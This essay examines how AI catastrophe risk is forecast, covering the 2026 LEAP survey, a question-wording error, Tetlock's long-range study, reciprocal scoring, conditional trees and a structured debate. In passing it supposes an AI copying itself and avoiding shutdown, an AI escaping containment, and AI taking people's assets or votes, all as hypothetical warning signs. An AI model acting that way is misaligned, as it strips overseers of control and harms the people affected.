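The ninth LEAP survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, in which more than one in ten of the people living when a five-year period begins have died by the time it ends. Panel members gave separate estimates for a scenario of slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a scenario of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

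| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

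All these numbers describe "risk from AI", but they depend heavily on how much harm is required. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the 50 deaths that would count as a harm event. A costly failure of a payment system could also count, even if it killed no one. A headline saying that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not would be accurate if it meant a harm event, but badly wrong if it meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

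The 2% and 10% figures each assume a particular pace of progress, so neither is an overall estimate. Someone who accepted both figures would put the risk by 2100 at 6% if they thought the two paces equally likely, or at 3.6% if they gave rapid progress a 20% chance. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave 12% with no such condition, so comparing that figure with LEAP's 10% cannot show whether experts have become less worried.

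Small details of wording can also decide whether an event counts. The median expert in the LEAP survey gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

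Catastrophe was defined as the death of 10% of people from any cause within five years. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly 4% of the people alive today would normally die in that time. Read literally, the definition would therefore be met if about another 6% died. The median expert gave a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Some of the panel may have counted only deaths beyond the usual number towards the 10%, while others counted all deaths.

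### The question LEAP did not ask

The institute's first LEAP report, in 2025, misdescribed one of the survey's questions. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress, but the question had asked panel members what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows that someone with a single belief could give quite different answers depending on which question they thought they were answering. The table adapts titotal's example of a person who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance.

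| Question | What the person expects of the panel | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Irrelevant | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A 90% chance if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 90% of members if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 36% or 20% |

The last row has two answers because the best one depends on the scoring rule. The best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, 36%, if the penalty is based on squared error, as it was in LEAP, and the median outcome, 20%, if it is based on absolute error.

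The calculation also works in reverse. With the same expectations about the panel, a person who answered 23% to the question LEAP actually asked would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. We can't correct the published figure this way, because nobody knows what each member expected of the panel or which question they thought they were answering. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it.

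The institute corrected the report. Ezra Karger told titotal that the error did not affect the main findings, and defended asking how the panel would vote. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes, so the forecast can be scored. A member who will vote "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of how everyone else will vote. These are good reasons to include such a question, but not to use it alone. titotal proposes asking people directly for their own beliefs and then adding a question that can be scored.

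The 2025 version of the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and a commenter on titotal's post thought even this much progress by 2030 was very unlikely. If the 2026 scenario was similar, the 2% estimate applies to a world with considerable progress, and the risk with no further progress might be lower.

### How far ahead skill lasts

Tetlock's 2005 study found that experts' accuracy on world politics declined towards chance at about five years. But he had also asked small groups of forecasters, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, longer-range questions, and by 2022 he could score their answers. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers subjects that change slowly, chosen to give the forecasters a reasonable chance.

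Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts if the subject was central to their work, and compared them with well-educated generalists. They also compared experts and generalists with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that gave every case the same probability, equal to how often such changes went on to occur, which nobody could have known at the time. The scores are on the 0 to 1 Brier scale.

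| Subject and horizon | No change | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

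At 25 years, experts on nuclear weapons had given an average of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the others. Non-experts had given 52% and 13%. Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders. Errors there grew about two and a half times as fast, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly ahead of the actual-frequency rule. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession.

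These results show that some forecasting skill can last 25 years, but they come from a narrow test. Only three countries changed their nuclear status in that time: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers had picked suitable questions, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so a study like this cannot show whether anyone can tell a probability of 2% from one of 0.2%.

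Experts on nuclear weapons overestimated the weapons' spread less than non-experts did. When experts thought a country more likely than not to become a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to overstate the risks in their own subject. The result covers only one field, but it does not support the suspicion that specialists, including AI experts, exaggerate the dangers they study.

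The 1997 group also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which is much closer to the problem of AI catastrophe.

| Average forecast of nuclear use within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on nuclear weapons | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No such attack happened in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better scores. A single attack would have reversed the ranking. The study concludes that forecasters who dismiss a risk more firmly than everyone else will have the best scores until the event occurs. The experts' lead is also no help in judging the 50-year and 100-year forecasts, because the two groups gave almost the same answers.

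### Paying people to predict each other

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its distant questions. This method scores forecasts against another group's forecast instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
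2. Members research the question, discuss it within their own team and enter individual forecasts.
3. The organisers calculate each team's median.
4. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

In theory, people who can't coordinate will look for an answer they expect others to reach independently. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

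Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can also do so without careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling, and they would earn the full prize in each case. The researchers suggest including at least one person whom the others know to be diligent. If Anna is certain to do the modelling, Bob and Charlie have to do it too in order to match her. But this works only if they believe that careful research leads everyone to the same answer, and careful people have reached estimates of the risk of extinction from AI that differ by a factor of ten or more.

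The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions with answers, in a randomised experiment where members of the public forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Judged by each person's middle estimate, the method worked about as well as rewarding people for matching the outcome. It did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts. The experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but it can't show what happens when the group they are trying to match is wrong.

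In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks in early August 2020 estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact, but when the researchers ranked the policies by estimated lives saved, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues treat this agreement as encouraging.

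The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error, since other projections at the time were also low. But the two teams had read many of the same models and news reports, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

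The scoring rule can also discourage a person who notices such an error from reporting it. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance, both teams' medians are 1%, and one forecaster has worked out the correct figure. The table compares three possible reports.

| Forecaster's report | Reciprocal penalty (squared distance from 1%) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.0981 |
| 5.5% | 0.0020 | 0.0920 |
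| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.0900 |

Lower is better in both columns. The Brier score favours the truth, while reciprocal scoring favours repeating the mistake. Someone who cares about both honesty and the prize will compromise. In Karger and colleagues' model, the best report is a weighted average:

report = (α × own belief + π × expected median of the other team) ÷ (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. If the two are equal, the forecaster says 5.5%. If the prize counts for nine times as much, the forecast falls to 1.9%. A larger prize makes people work harder, but it also gives them more reason to hide an unusual conclusion.

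Of the 19 participants in the COVID-19 study who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%. The researchers argue that large teams reduce the problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster who finds it can safely use it. Large teams help with missing facts, but they do little when both teams know the same facts and share a habit of reasoning, such as assuming that the world changes slowly.

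### Early signs of a distant outcome

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that would change people's minds about the distant risk. Forecasts of these events can be scored, which would give forecasters some feedback. But events that are both reasonably likely and informative are hard to find.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for informative forecasting questions. A conditional tree starts with one event and branches according to whether it happens. Each branch leads to another event, and the ends of the branches give the probability of the final outcome. For example, the first event could be that AI shows a specified dangerous ability by 2030, and the final outcome could be that people fail to contain an AI system by 2050.

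| Dangerous ability by 2030? | Containment failure by 2050? | Chance of this path | Extinction risk on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (20%) | Yes (25%) | 5% | 30% |
| Yes | No (75%) | 15% | 2% |
| No (80%) | Yes (5%) | 4% | 10% |
| No | No (95%) | 76% | 0.5% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives an overall risk of about 2.6%. The risk rises to 9% if the dangerous ability appears by 2030 and falls to about 1% if it doesn't. The tree shows in advance how much a forecaster should revise their estimate in either case.

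To build real trees, the researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and the extinction risk they would assign if it happened and if it didn't.

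The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores low if the event would be alarming but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would change nobody's mind. They expressed the value as a percentage of the most any question could provide.

| Question | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
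| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Best AI question from existing forecasting sites | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The popular questions are mostly about new capabilities, and forecasters who already expect powerful AI learn little about the risk of extinction from seeing it arrive. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the new questions to the public.

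Even the best question, however, provides only about 6% of the possible information, and it may take until 2050 to resolve. The values also depend on eight people's predictions of their own future opinions. These people may not change their minds as they expect, and they may be wrong about how early events are linked to extinction. In the invented tree, cutting the risk on the first path from 30% to 3% would halve the overall estimate, and no outcome before the catastrophe itself could show which figure was better.

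Conditional trees also take a lot of work to make. Interviews and question writing took up much of a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing this work with shorter interviews and language models. They plan to check in 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would, which would test one of the method's main assumptions.

### Eight weeks of debate

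In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. It brought together 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and members of the effective altruism community. They read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

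The sceptics and the concerned group were forecasting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In some cases, even these changes had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

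Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed about what would happen after that, including whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

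One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, and on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

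When the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The same two groups can therefore differ by a factor of more than 150 or only 1.3, depending on the definition and the deadline. Several sceptics also said that even 1% would be a high risk, so their low estimates did not mean they thought the problem unimportant.

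Structured debate is useful for finding where two sides disagree, but it cannot show which side is right. If the participants had converged, the cause might have been politeness or fatigue as much as better reasoning. They also came from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so they are a poor guide to how a typical expert would respond. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues may have learned something, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, the whole group can stay wrong for a long time.

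### What a reader can check

Before comparing two estimates, a reader should check the number of deaths, the deadline, the cause and any condition each one specifies, and whether the people surveyed gave their own beliefs or predicted someone else's. Open Philanthropy found that vague wording and missing data make many old long-range forecasts impossible to judge, so it is also worth asking who would decide whether the event had happened, and from what records.

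**Coherence across horizons.** A cumulative risk can never fall as the deadline moves further away, and it should grow at a rate the forecaster can explain. If f is the risk in one period and stays constant, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% risk every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. In the long-range study, most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave probabilities for later dates that were too low by this standard. The same arithmetic converts the LEAP medians into an average risk per year.

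| Implied AI catastrophe risk per year | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

Nothing here is contradictory. The rapid-progress figures would make sense if the danger were greatest while society was adapting to powerful AI and then fell by half. Someone who expects the danger to keep growing as AI improves should not accept them. (Medians can hide inconsistencies in individual answers, so the best check uses each person's own forecasts.)

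When forecasters say in advance what would change their minds, readers can later check whether they updated as they said they would. The institute's debate report gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appears and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is almost exactly 1%. If the sign appears and the sceptic still says 1%, either the earlier answer was wrong or the sceptic should be able to point to other, reassuring news. Small revisions in the same direction year after year also suggest a problem, since a forecaster who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now.

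Some of the reasons behind an estimate can be tested long before the estimate itself. On the LEAP panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If an AI-driven event ever kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, the panel thinks there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. The government response in the months after such an event would be direct evidence about one of the optimists' main reasons for a low estimate.
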